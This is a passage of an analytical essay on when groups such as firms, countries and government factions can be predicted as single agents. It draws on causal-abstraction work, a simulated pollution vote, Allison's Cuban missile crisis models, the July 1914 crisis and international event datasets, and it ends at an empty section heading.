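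The results support the approximation but don't show that it fits better than a model of two separate minds, because the researchers compared the group model only with a version of itself that ignored the instructions. They also designed the scenes so that the pair shared a goal. A model with one mind per team can't represent a misunderstanding between teammates, and it would do badly with a manager who hides losses from the board. Lawsuits and leaked emails often concern such cases, so a predictor would need to switch to modeling separate minds when it found signs of a misunderstanding or deception.

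The instructions helped because the human wanted the robot to act on them. For the same reason, an internal email asking the accounts department to delay all payments until Friday probably contains more evidence about a firm's plans than a press release about its commitment to suppliers.

Ying and colleagues also found that the model could go wrong if the human stood idle for a few extra steps, because it assumes nearly optimal behaviour. An earlier method by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, handles poor planning better. It assumes that an agent plans a limited distance ahead, acts, and then plans again, so it can infer that someone wants the blue gem even if they waste their only key on the wrong door and never reach the gem. Organisations also plan imperfectly, and a failed merger can be as informative about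 a company's aims as a successful one.

### A group agent in each member's head

The members of a group may also imagine the group agent themselves. *Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting through an "Imagined We"* (2025) compares human hunters with two kinds of artificial ones. Hunters of the first kind imagine a "we", a single agent that controls them all like parts of its body. Each hunter infers what "we" intend from everyone's movements, including its own, and then does its part. Hunters of the second kind learn by trial and error and share the reward for every catch.

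People and the hunters with an imagined "we" kept catching prey when there were more animals to choose from or the animals moved faster, because each group committed to a single animal. The reward-sharing hunters did not keep catching prey. In one demonstration, three of them chased three different animals and caught nothing. Their common interest was not enough to give them a common goal. Hunters with an imagined "we" also cooperated successfully with people.

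These results fit an individual-level explanation in one respect, since each hunter has a separate idea of the group, and these ideas can disagree. In a demonstration in *Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting*, one hunter at first thinks "we" are after one animal, while the other two think "we" are after another. Eventually all three settle on the same animal and catch it. An observer needs three variables to represent their goals until they agree, but only one afterwards. The same may be true of a new coalition government whose parties spend their first months working out what their agreement commits them to.

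Observers can estimate how firmly people are committed to a shared goal. *Inferring Joint Commitment from Observed Coordination* reports two experiments in which 785 participants watched two farmers harvest berries. Participants judged the farmers more committed when each depended on the other to avoid a bad result, and when the two had already coordinated successfully several times. A Bayesian model had predicted both effects. A predictor could look for the same signs in records of firms, such as joint ventures that neither firm could run alone and contracts that the partners keep renewing.

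Researchers can also measure how closely people work together without assuming any goal, as *Teams without teams* (2026) does with the revision histories of Wikipedia pages. The method uses only who made each change, when, to which page, which earlier change it built on, and what kind of change it was. From this it estimates how far the editors coordinate, depend on one another, specialise in different roles and form a bounded group. If these measurements predicted the next edit as well as a shared goal did, adding the goal would make the theory longer without improving the prediction. The goal would be more useful if an administrator locked the page and the same editors took their argument to the discussion page.

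## When one agent per country can stand in for its citizens

In the maze scenes described above, a model that treated a human and a robot as one mind predicted well because the two shared a goal. A model that predicts documents needs to know when it can safely replace a group's members with a single agent. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose a definition in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* and try it on simulated countries.

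Their definition treats a group as one agent if two models of it agree. The detailed model contains every member. The simpler one contains only the group, which responds rationally to its own utility function (a function that assigns higher numbers to better outcomes). The models must also agree about what happens after an intervention, such as a tax on some of the members. Kirman's representative investor would fail this test because it matches the market only until the authorities change the margin rules.

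### Two models that must agree

The detailed model is a causal game, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and some of the causes are decisions. A second layer of the diagram records how each value comes about. For a decision, this is the player's policy, meaning what the player would do given the available information. In a standard example, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other football. The first layer contains where each of them goes and how much they enjoy it. The second contains each person's probability of choosing the opera, which depends on the other's.

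Jørgensen and colleagues mostly assume that each player chooses a best response to the others' policies, as Ann did to Bob and Cat's plan. Policies that are all best responses to one another form a Nash equilibrium. The couple's game has three equilibria: both go to the opera, both go to football, or each independently picks their own favourite two times in three.

Causal abstraction connects this game to a simpler one. It needs a translation τ from what the members do to what the group does, and a translation ω from interventions on the members to interventions on the group. The simpler model is valid if, for every intervention y that ω can translate,

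P(τ(V) after y) = P(V* after ω(y))

where V is everything that happens in the detailed model and V* is everything that happens in the simpler one. In other words, changing the members and then summarising what they do must give the same result as changing the group directly. "No intervention" is one of the cases, so the simpler model also has to fit ordinary behaviour.

A group can meet this condition even if no member has the group's aim. Some AI systems learn through two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor aims only for a high prediction and the critic only for an accurate one, yet the whole system pursues the reward. Kenton and colleagues suggested drawing such a system as a single agent that maximises reward, but did not justify doing so. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this is legitimate, at least when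 the system makes a single decision.

A firm could work the same way. Suppose a manager always picks the plan an analyst rates highest, and the analyst cares only about forecasting profits accurately. If a new competitor makes plan B more profitable than plan A, the analyst's forecasts change and the manager switches to B. An outsider could predict the switch by assuming the firm wants profit, although neither employee does.

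Conversely, members with identical aims may not form one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two players with a shared utility function. Two departments of a firm that both use the same old software are in a similar position. Keeping it is worth 1 to the firm, moving together to a new system is worth 2, and using different systems is worth nothing. Neither department can help the firm by switching alone, so they may never switch. A single agent in charge of both would switch at once. The one-agent model therefore misses the possible outcome in which both keep the old software, so it isn't a valid abstraction. It becomes valid if each department expects the other to follow its lead, so whether the firm is an agent can depend on how its departments reason about each other.

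### Agents that don't care what happens

If a utility function gives every outcome the same number, every action maximises it, so one could describe a stone as a perfectly rational agent that is indifferent to everything. Jørgensen and colleagues accept that this description leads to no false predictions, but it does not help predict anything.

They therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose policy differs between at least two situations. A change in behaviour is not enough, since a heater that switches on below 18 degrees behaves differently in January and July but has the same policy in both. If its owner resets it to 16 degrees after electricity prices rise, the policy changes, and a model that includes the owner's decision could represent a non-trivial agent.

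The condition excludes the stone, but it does not exclude a system whose policy changes for no reason, because any policy is consistent with an agent that is indifferent between outcomes. The utility function is useful for predicting the group's policy only if it also rules out some of the policies the group could have adopted.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold:

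1. The members' policies are all fixed, whatever happens elsewhere in the model.
2. The simpler model keeps every distinction in the information that the group's decision depends on.
3. The simpler model is a valid abstraction, and every change one could make to it corresponds to a possible change in the detailed model.

The first condition describes an office where everyone follows a manual that nobody revises. This is the purest case of the role-based explanation, and by the theorem, such an office has no adaptable aims of its own.

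The second condition helps prevent a mistake that is easy to make with documents. Suppose an insurance office approves 90 per cent of small claims and 30 per cent of large ones, and a newspaper reports only the overall approval rate. If the share of large claims rises from 20 to 60 per cent, the overall rate falls from 78 to 54 per cent. Readers may conclude that the company has decided to be stricter, although every clerk still follows the same manual.

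In most firms, some staff adjust their policies to circumstances, so the theorem will rarely rule out agency for a whole firm. It could rule out agency for part of a firm, such as an automated payments system. Jørgensen and colleagues present the theorem as a first example and leave to later work a fuller theory of when collective agency emerges.

### Five countries vote on pollution

To see how far the definition works in practice, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with between 99 and 412 citizens each, 1,000 in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

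a·q − b·q² − d·Q²

where q is the citizen's own country's pollution and Q is the total for all five countries. One can read a as the benefit of pollution, such as cheap goods, b as the rate at which this benefit runs out, and d as the harm from the world total. The numbers a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. The interventions lower citizens' values of a by up to 0.1, as a tax or a campaign might.

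The simpler model replaces each country's citizens with one agent, whose utility function has the same form:

A·q − B·q² − D·Q²

It follows that a rational country chooses

q = α/2 − δ·Q, with α = A/B and δ = D/B

A higher α makes the country pollute more, and a higher δ makes it hold back more when the world total is high. The largest country has a δ of about 0.82 when its citizens' preferences are average. With that value, it will raise its own pollution by 0.45 units when the other four cut theirs by 1 unit. For the smallest country, the increase is about 0.17 units. The model can therefore predict how one country would react to another's new policy, which Jørgensen and colleagues list as one of its possible uses.

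They compared three voting procedures:

- **Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG).** Citizens report their utility functions, and a system of payments makes it best for them to be honest. The country then chooses the pollution level that gives its citizens the highest total utility.
- **Median voting.** The country adopts the median of its citizens' votes.
- **Random dictator.** A lottery picks one citizen, whose utility function then determines the country's choice.

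For the first two procedures, the researchers estimated each country's δ by changing preferences only in the other countries and measuring how that country's pollution varied with the world total. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to compute each country's α from the changes in citizens' preferences. They tested the model on 500 further interventions, against a baseline that predicted no change in pollution. The errors below are average absolute errors, summed over the five countries.

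| Voting procedure | Error with one agent per country | Error of the baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

For comparison, average preferences under VCG would lead to total pollution of about 8.3 units before any intervention. The agent model's errors under VCG and median voting are therefore small, even for the largest country, where they were 0.022 and 0.035 respectively.

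### How the voting procedure makes the difference

Using one agent per country worked well in two of the cases and badly in the third. The citizens and their initial preferences were the same in all three, so only the procedure can explain the difference. As with the three judges, knowing what the members want is not enough to predict what the group will do.

The VCG result is the least surprising, because the sum of utility functions of this form has the same form. A country that uses VCG is therefore exactly the kind of agent the simpler model assumes, and the remaining error comes from the network's imperfect estimates of α. Median voting is a better test because a country that votes this way isn't guaranteed to have such a utility function. The model probably works because the median citizen does have one, and in a country with hundreds of citizens, an intervention that changes who the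 median citizen is usually replaces them with someone similar.

Under a random dictator, each country acts as an agent once the lottery has picked someone, but it is a different agent each time, so no single utility function predicts them all. The baseline's error is almost four times as large as under the other procedures, which suggests that the choice of dictator affects pollution much more than the interventions do. The researchers even helped the model by setting δ to the average of the citizens' own values, because the lottery would have biased their usual estimate.

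A predictor given the dictators' identities could do very well by modelling those five people. The country is like the one-man company, except that the person in charge changes every year. Its records would support an explanation in terms of individuals and the rule that determines whose wishes count. By contrast, a country that sets policy by median vote could replace many of its citizens without changing its policy much, as long as the newcomers had a similar spread of opinions.

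The experiment is weaker evidence that an agent model is the best one. The baseline assumes that interventions have no effect, so any model that learned roughly what effects they have would beat it. Jørgensen and colleagues did not compare their model with one that predicted pollution directly from citizens' preferences, without a national utility function.

The agent model was also loosely constrained, because the network's input included changes to the citizens of all five countries and it could assign any α to any country. Setting α = 2(q + δ·Q) for each country makes the model reproduce any five pollution levels exactly. A sufficiently flexible network could therefore, in principle, learn the results of any deterministic voting procedure, even one that gave countries no stable preferences. A stricter test would let each country's α depend only on its own citizens. If changes abroad seemed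 to alter a country's own preferences, that would count against the one-agent model.

Jørgensen and colleagues describe the simulation as a proof of concept and say they put simplicity before realism. They chose the same form of utility function for citizens and countries. They also had complete information about everyone's preferences and could rerun the simulation with those preferences changed. The network had a thousand such experiments. A historian has the record of only one history, and is lucky to find a few reforms in any one country that come close to an experiment, as the change in British child allowances did.

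A predictor that learns from documents will therefore usually have to guess whether a one-agent model would stay accurate under an intervention. The results suggest basing this guess on how the group makes decisions. A constitution or set of voting rules that combines members' views the same way each time is some reason to expect one agent to be enough. If control passes unpredictably between people who want different things, the predictor should track those people individually.

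### Agents made of agents

The simulated citizens shape what their countries do, but the countries never try to shape what their citizens want. Real countries often do, for example through schools and propaganda. Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, argues that we lack a good mathematical theory of agents that consist of other agents, and sets three requirements for one:

1. The theory should represent the whole and its parts as the same type of object. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract would not qualify.
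2. It should be able to describe real situations, including conflict between the levels.
3. Its objects should have something like beliefs and goals.

Kulveit compares the present situation to the time before game theory, when people understood cooperation and conflict informally from warfare, gambling and board games, but few expected mathematics to help. Like List, Kulveit uses Dennett's intentional stance to decide whether a collection of agents is itself an agent.

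In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an interview with Filan, Kulveit said that social choice theory, the mathematics of voting, covers only the members' influence on the group. A theory should also be able to express that a corporation wants its employees to be more loyal. The hardest example is a cult. Its members approve of what they are doing, so their utility functions fit the cult's aims perfectly, and a theory that covered only conflicts of interest would not identify a problem. Kulveit thinks the members have lost some of their agency to the cult. Belonging to a well-functioning family, by contrast, makes its members more capable.

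A government's influence on its citizens' opinions would complicate a predictor's work. If a government campaigns for a war for a year and then holds a referendum on it, the voters' opinions will predict the result very well. But a predictor that attributed the country's policy to its citizens would miss the government's role in forming those opinions.

One reviewer of Kulveit's proposal agreed that we should be able to say when a system of agents is a single agent, but was not convinced that hierarchy is the right way to think about it. The reviewer suggested a simple alternative, in which a choice shows intent only if some set of beliefs and preferences would make it strictly the best one. Suppose two players each flip a coin to choose heads or tails. Each may have a good reason to do this, such as believing that an opponent would exploit any predictable choice. But a single agent controlling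 both players could never strictly prefer a random mixture of results to the best of them. The players therefore have intent separately but not together. If both simply chose heads, they could have it together as well.

Some readers of the essay doubted that it is useful to describe a person's mind, one of Kulveit's main examples, as several agents. Others pointed out that economists and political scientists use mathematics for particular parts of complex systems and combine many methods to understand the whole. This seems an accurate account of how people now study firms and states, but a predictor that has to weigh group-level explanations against individual-level ones needs a common way to express both.

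*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) represents an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, which expresses both what the agent expects and what it favours. The paper is about the inside of neural networks, but its mathematics is general. Combining several agents' distributions gives another distribution, so a group is the same type of object as its members, which meets Kulveit's first requirement. An agent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. A member benefits from joining a group if its expected welfare is higher under the group's distribution than under its own.

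Suppose two business partners both favour expansion and give it a probability of 0.80. The first partner gives a dividend 0.19 and repaying debt 0.01, while the second has these two the other way round. There are two standard ways to combine them:

| | Expansion | Dividend | Repaying debt | First partner's expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First partner alone | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | −0.54 |
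| Average of the two | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.81 |
| Multiplied together and rescaled | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.51 |

In the last row, each probability is the square root of the product, rescaled so that the three add up to one. Averaging makes the first partner worse off, because debt repayment becomes ten times as likely. Multiplying makes both partners better off, because it favours the option they agree on. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never benefit one member without harming another. Multiplying can benefit everyone if there are at least three outcomes, but not if there are only two. They also show that for some collections of agents, no choice of weights benefits every member.

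Lee and colleagues liken averaging to a random dictatorship, in which the group uses one member's distribution, chosen with a probability equal to that member's weight. The agent model failed in the pollution simulation because the same kind of procedure made the country unpredictable. Here the problem is that the procedure makes the group a bad deal for its members, who may therefore have reason to leave.

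The theory fits organisations less well in one respect. Lee and colleagues treat what an agent expects and what it wants as the same thing, which makes some sense for networks that learn by prediction. But a firm may be almost certain that it will go bankrupt and still try everything to avoid bankruptcy. A predictor would need to separate the firm's beliefs from its aims to explain its records.

### Does agency depend on the observer?

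Even with a perfect theory of agents at every level, somebody has to decide where one agent ends and another begins. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that a system is an agent only relative to a reference frame, a set of choices made by the observer. They start from a definition with four conditions and argue that each one requires such a choice.

The first condition is a boundary between the agent and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick, which may count as part of the person holding it or as an object in the world, depending on what the person is doing. Similarly, a firm's contractors may count as part of the firm or as part of its surroundings.

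An agent must also be the source of its own actions. We don't say that a wall decided to fall when a wrecking ball hits it, because the energy came from elsewhere. It is less obvious whether a subsidiary that carries out its parent company's decisions is the source of its actions, and the answer depends on which causes the observer includes in the model.

The third condition is a goal. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees", and a rock on a hillside fits the goal of rolling down. An observer needs some principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to dismiss these goals as meaningless.

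Finally, an agent must adapt, and observers can disagree about what counts as adapting. When a shop cuts its prices in January, one observer may say it is adapting, while another may say it is following the same pricing rule it has used for twenty years.

Abel and colleagues say that their argument is philosophical and that they have neither a formal definition of a frame nor a proof. The results described above partly support their argument. Whether two departments with the same aims count as one agent or two depends on which kind of rationality the model assumes. Jørgensen and colleagues had to choose a boundary, a form of utility function and a measure of error before they could ask whether a country was an agent.

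But the choice of frame doesn't settle the answer. Once the researchers had made their choices, the one-agent model failed under a random dictator, and it would have failed however willing the observer was to treat the country as one agent. Some frames are also more useful than others. Abel and colleagues suggest that one could develop Dennett's idea into a principle for choosing frames by how well they predict or explain. A predictor that favours short, accurate theories already has such a principle, since drawing a firm's boundary in the wrong place will lead to less accurate predictions or a longer theory.

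Two good predictors may choose different frames because they have different records or different questions. A bank that has only a company's accounts and loan history may predict best by treating the company as one borrower that wants to stay solvent. A union that has spent years negotiating with the company's factory managers, and knows which ones will ignore head office, may need a separate agent for each factory.

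## States, parties and movements in news and history

Historians also have to choose whether to treat a government as one agent or as many smaller agents within it. The political scientist Graham Allison made this choice explicit in a 1969 study of the Cuban missile crisis, which he later expanded into the book *Essence of Decision*. In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed nuclear missile sites that the Soviet Union was building in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and after thirteen days the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to take the missiles back. Allison explained the crisis three times, with a different kind of actor each time.

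### One crisis, three explanations

Allison's first model treats each government as a single rational actor, and the analyst using it looks for an aim that would make sense of every detail of the government's behaviour. Analysts in the 1960s noticed that the Soviet Union was preparing sites in Cuba for intermediate-range missiles as well as medium-range ones. The intermediate-range missiles cost more and were easier to spot, and a few medium-range missiles would have been enough to protect Cuba from invasion. The analysts concluded that Soviet leaders wanted to reduce the American lead in nuclear weapons. This explains the size and mix of the deployment, but not why the sites had no camouflage. The Soviet Union took great trouble to ship the missiles in secret, then left them in the open, in a layout that American analysts recognised from sites in the Soviet Union.

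The second model treats a government as a set of large organisations that follow routines. It easily explains the missing camouflage, because the construction crews built the sites as they always had at home, where they had never had to hide them. But no Soviet routine called for nuclear missiles in the Caribbean, so the model cannot explain why anyone sent them.

In the third model, decisions result from bargaining among officials who have different jobs, opinions and amounts of influence. It explains how the United States chose a blockade. On the first day, Kennedy and most of his advisers leaned towards an air strike. Over the following days Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, and Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, helped to win support for a blockade, while the military chiefs kept pressing for an attack. The model explains the end of the crisis less well. On 27 October Kennedy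 secretly offered to remove American missiles from Turkey, although most of his advisers had argued against such a trade that day. He told only a handful of them about the offer, so most of the officials in the bargaining had no part in it.

The first model corresponds to a group-agent explanation and the second to a role-based one. The third is mostly an individual-level explanation but partly role-based, because an official's job affects what they want and can do.

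Allison compared the analyst to someone who watches a chess game on a screen and cannot see who is moving the pieces. The viewer naturally assumes that each side has one player trying to win. After several games, the viewer might suspect that separate organisations move the pieces by fixed routines, or that several players bargain over each move. One clue would be a move that sacrifices a knight so that a rook on the same side can control a corner. Such a move is useful evidence for a predictor because a single player would be unlikely to make it. The missing camouflage is useful evidence for the same reason.

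Allison described his three accounts of the Cuban Missile Crisis as exercises in generating hypotheses, and three plausible accounts of one event do not test the models behind them. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the internal logic of all three models and concluded that they need substantial reformulation. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argues that even the revised 1999 edition of Allison's book fails to explain the crisis. To compare the models, a predictor would need definite probabilities from each of them for many events.

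### Two voices from Berlin

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Within six weeks most of Europe's great powers were at war. The political scientist Hans Morgenthau attributed this to a single motive, the states' fear of a change in the balance of power, which he said set Austria-Hungary against Serbia and led Germany, Russia and France to support their allies.

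Treating the state as an agent with a goal explains Austria-Hungary's actions quite well. 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914*, by the historian Annika Mombauer, describes a meeting on 7 July at which Austro-Hungarian ministers agreed to provoke a war with an ultimatum that Serbia would almost certainly reject. Only the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, disagreed. Austria-Hungary delivered the ultimatum on 23 July, just as the French president was leaving Russia, so that France and Russia could not easily plan a response together. A state pursuing a goal would choose its timing this way. Routine also contributed to the delay, since many soldiers were on harvest leave and recalling them would have put the food supply at risk.

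Vienna's ultimatum to Serbia shows why a predictor should separate a communication act from the aim behind it. Serbia accepted nearly all of the ten demands, but the envoy who delivered them had instructions to break off relations however Serbia replied. Anyone who read the demands as a list of what Vienna wanted would have expected the crisis to end with Serbia's reply.

The German government at first expressed a single position, partly because superiors corrected officials who departed from it. In the first days after the murder, the German ambassador in Vienna advised the Austrians against hasty steps. Kaiser Wilhelm II wrote on the ambassador's report that this was "None of his business", and the ambassador stopped urging caution. On 5 July Wilhelm promised Austria-Hungary full support, even if it led to war with Russia.

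By the end of the month this unity had gone. Wilhelm read Serbia's reply and decided that every reason for war had disappeared. Rauchensteiner recounts in *The First World War* (2014) that Wilhelm now thought a British proposal for the Austrians to halt in Belgrade was worth considering. The British government then told Berlin that it could not stay out of a war involving France. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, telegraphed Vienna that Germany would honour the alliance but would not let Austria-Hungary "pull us recklessly" into a general war.

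In a memorandum to the chancellor on 29 July, the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, argued instead for mobilising against Russia. The collection German History in Documents and Images publishes the memorandum as *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*. The next day Moltke urged the Austrians to mobilise at once. According to the memoirs of his Austrian counterpart, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the Austrian foreign minister compared the messages from Berlin and asked who was in charge there, Moltke or Bethmann Hollweg.

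Predicting the messages requires an answer to the foreign minister's question. Separate variables for the aims of the chancellor and the general staff fit the messages better than a single variable for Germany's aims. With a single variable, the messages contradict each other, unless Germany had the same aims throughout and changed its advice when it learned that Britain would fight. That explanation fits the chancellor, but Moltke went on giving the same advice.

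Their offices explain much of the difference. Germany's war plan depended on defeating France before Russia was ready, so any chief of staff would have worried about losing days. Rauchensteiner describes a compulsion to act first that led military leaders on every side to demand the next step immediately. The German constitution also made the chancellor and the chief of staff answer separately to the Kaiser, and no cabinet had to reconcile their advice. In early July, one note in a margin had been enough to make an ambassador comply, but in late July nobody made Moltke comply, and the Kaiser himself was wavering. A predictor should therefore allow for a state's unity breaking down within a few weeks.

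Austria-Hungary might have ignored even a united German appeal for restraint, because it had already declared war on Serbia on 28 July and was unwilling to stop. According to 1914-1918-online, the chancellor's attempt at restraint came far too late and was too weak. Germany's declaration of war on Russia on 1 August therefore doesn't show that Moltke's advice determined what Vienna did.

It was also unclear who had acted for Serbia. The head of Serbian military intelligence was behind the assassination, but the Serbian government had not approved it. Officials in Vienna blamed Serbia as a whole before they had much evidence. Franz Ferdinand had opposed a war with Serbia and clashed with Conrad about it, so Princip killed one of the few people in a position to prevent the war that followed. An account with no unit smaller than "Austria-Hungary" cannot include this fact.

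### Would it take a miracle?

Scholars of international relations still write about what Germany or Russia wanted. Wendt (2004), in *The state as person in international theory*, observes that scholars of nearly every school do this, but that most of them, when asked whether states really have beliefs and interests, reply that states are only "as if" persons and that the real actors are people. Wendt thinks they concede this too easily. He argues that theories that ascribe purposes to states work well, and that this would be a miracle if the purposes did not refer to anything real.

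This resembles List's argument from indispensability and has the same weakness. How surprising the success is depends on how well the theories predict compared with their rivals. Kirman showed that economists kept using the representative consumer for decades because it was mathematically convenient, so popularity is poor evidence. Wendt also notes that attributing intentions to a group gives reliable predictions from relatively little information about individuals, which is useful whether or not the intentions are real.

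Wendt collects five objections to the view that a state's intentions are nothing more than those of its members. One is that the view is circular, because the members are citizens, and nobody can be a citizen without a state. An individualist can answer this as Weber did, by counting people's ideas about the state among their motives. Another objection, which Wendt calls arguably decisive, is that nobody can wage a war or impose sanctions alone. But the same can be true of lifting a piano, and Ludwig's analysis of sentences about such joint actions needs no agent beyond the people involved.

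The objection that matters most for prediction is that a state's intentions can outlast every one of its members, as Wendt suggests. He also suggests that the American intention to invade Iraq may have depended little on which officials held it. If this is right, a variable for the state will remain predictive after the people have changed. One can test this by looking at what happens when leaders are replaced at random moments.

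Wendt argues that states are real actors even if their intentions merely *supervene* on those of their members. Under supervenience, two states whose members had identical intentions would have identical intentions too, although many different sets of members could produce the same result. The contract case challenges this idea because the three judges' opinions stayed the same while the ruling depended on the voting procedure. Wendt could reply that the members' intentions include a commitment to a particular procedure, but this saves the claim only by counting the rules as part of those intentions. Wendt prefers a stronger view, emergence, in which a group's shared meanings also help determine what its members intend.

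Wendt also points out that no leader knows everything that the state knows. Nobody understands all of the thousands of specialised tasks in a modern war, yet armies manage to fight. A predictor that treated all of a state's knowledge as its president's would therefore make mistakes. It could avoid them by representing ministries and their files, without having to attribute aims to them.

Replying to Wendt, Colin Wight agreed that a state is more than its members but held that its intentions reduce to theirs. *Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005) questions whether any real state is the perfect corporate agent Wendt describes, and adds that such a state would be suspect if it existed. Germany in July 1914 supports the doubt about real states. Wendt's corporate actor has a central authority that can impose binding decisions on its members, and Germany had one only on paper.

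Neumann's *Beware of organicism* (2004) discusses the idea that a state's self is a narrative. Politicians, teachers and historians tell such narratives, and people who believe them may vote or fight accordingly. A predictor would then need to represent the narrative, and speeches and schoolbooks would contain plenty of evidence about it. The narrative's influence on people would not make the state an agent.

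### How news becomes a list of states

Researchers who want to test such ideas on thousands of events usually start from datasets that software has extracted from the news. Two of the best known are GDELT (the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone) and ICEWS (the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System), which began as a project of the American defence research agency DARPA. In both, the basic record consists of a date, a source, an action and a target, or "who did what to whom". A report of the events of 23 July 1914 would become something like this:

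| Date | Source | Action | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July 1914 | Austria-Hungary | gives ultimatum | Serbia |

The actions come from a scheme called CAMEO, which has 20 main categories, from public statements to mass violence, and many finer ones. The actors come from dictionaries that translate "Washington", "the White House" and the name of the current president into a code for the United States government. Additional codes can mark an actor as a country's military, opposition, police or business. With these codes, a dataset could have kept Moltke's messages apart from Bethmann Hollweg's, if newspapers had reported them. But many studies add up the events by country, and both men's messages would then count as Germany appealing to Austria-Hungary.

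If the coding names a state as the source of each action, a model fitted to the data will have variables for states, and their presence is not evidence that states are agents. The coding also often replaces the names of individuals with the name of their country, which makes it harder to find support for an individual-level explanation. ICEWS keeps a more specific name for each actor, so researchers can sometimes undo the aggregation to compare leaders with states.

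Event records also don't separate an event from a report of it, a distinction that Scientist AI's data format is meant to keep. When a newspaper reports that one government threatened another, the software records a threat rather than a report of one. The distinction matters because several newspapers may report the same incident, or one that never happened.

POLECAT, which replaced ICEWS in 2023, uses newer language-processing methods and a simpler scheme of 16 event types. Its records still have an actor and a recipient, so its users face the same choice about how to group the actors.

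### Relations without goals

A dataset with states in every row doesn't force a model to give the states aims. O'Connor, Stewart and Smith (2013), in *Learning to Extract International Relations from Political Context*, started from about 6.5 million news articles and extracted the phrases that connected one country to another, such as "meet with" or "fire at". Their model had to sort the phrases into types without a list of types to start from. It assumes that at any given time, each ordered pair of countries has a certain mixture of relations, and that each relation tends to produce certain phrases. In simplified form, the probability that an article uses phrase w for what country s does to country r at time t is

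P(w | s, r, t) = Σₖ θₖ(s, r, t) · φₖ(w)

Here θₖ is the share of relation k in the pair's dealings, and φₖ(w) is how often that relation produces the phrase. If 70 per cent of the dealings between two countries are diplomatic and 30 per cent are violent, and "meet with" makes up 10 per cent of diplomatic phrases and none of the violent ones, the probability of that phrase is 7 per cent. The model does not represent what either country wants, but it learned sensible types of relation, and the researchers used the results to track the rise and fall of conflicts.

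*Bayesian Poisson Tensor Factorization for Inferring Multilateral Relations from Sparse Dyadic Event Counts* (Schein, Paisley and colleagues, 2015) uses coded events from GDELT and ICEWS to look for patterns that involve many countries at once. Each pattern has a weight for every sender, receiver, type of action and period. The expected number of events from a pattern is the product of the four relevant weights, and the expected total is the sum over all patterns. For example, a pattern with weights of 2, 3, 0.5 and 1 contributes three events. If the weight for the period rises from 1 to 2 the next month, the pattern contributes six, and its contribution doubles for every other pair of countries too.

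One pattern the method found matched the six-country talks on North Korea's nuclear programme. The method also predicted missing events better than older techniques for breaking down such tables. A later model by Schein and colleagues grouped countries into communities and described how the communities treat one another. Like the earlier method, it did not include goals.

These results weaken any claim that understanding international news requires ascribing aims to states. Past patterns of interaction are often enough to predict how many meetings and clashes will occur next month. But a model based only on those patterns can't be used to predict what a government will do if its usual means stop working. If sanctions close a country's ports, for example, its past dealings contain little information about whether it will smuggle, negotiate or attack. A variable for the country's aims could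 justify the added complexity in such cases, but these studies did not test this.

### Preferences from votes

Votes in the United Nations General Assembly come closer to revealing what states want. Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, give each state a position on a single scale in each year. The scale largely reflects how a state stands towards the international order that the United States leads. The probability that a state votes for a resolution has the form

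P(yes) = Φ(c − b · θ)

where θ is the state's position, b is how sharply the resolution divides states along the scale, c is how easily it attracts support, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. With b = 1 and c = 0.5, a state at −0.5 votes yes with a probability of 84 per cent and a state at 1.5 with a probability of 16 per cent. A second threshold separates abstentions from votes against.

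Simpler measures count how often two states vote alike, which can mislead when the agenda changes. Suppose two states agree on 80 of 100 votes one year and on 60 of 100 the next. Their preferences may have diverged, or the assembly may have held more votes on a subject that has always divided them. Bailey and colleagues distinguish the two cases by using the many almost identical resolutions that the assembly votes on year after year. If both states vote on these resolutions as they did before, their preferences probably haven't changed and the drop in agreement comes from the new agenda.

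The researchers call the positions preferences. They are useful for comparing governments over time, but they are weak evidence that a state has aims of its own, because a delegation that always copied its neighbour's vote would also get a position on the scale. The repeated resolutions weaken the evidence further. A state that gives the same answer to the same question each year could be pursuing a goal or repeating last year's instructions. As with the firm that kept buying cheap rivals, researchers can tell which only by observing the state in varied circumstances.

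A position on the scale also doesn't show whose preference it is. Mattes, Leeds and Carroll (2015), in *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change*, found that a country's UN votes changed more when a new leader depended on different groups of supporters from the old one, and that this mattered more in non-democracies than in democracies. In non-democracies, what looks like the state's preference may be the preference of whoever is in power and the people who keep them there.

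### When a leader dies in office

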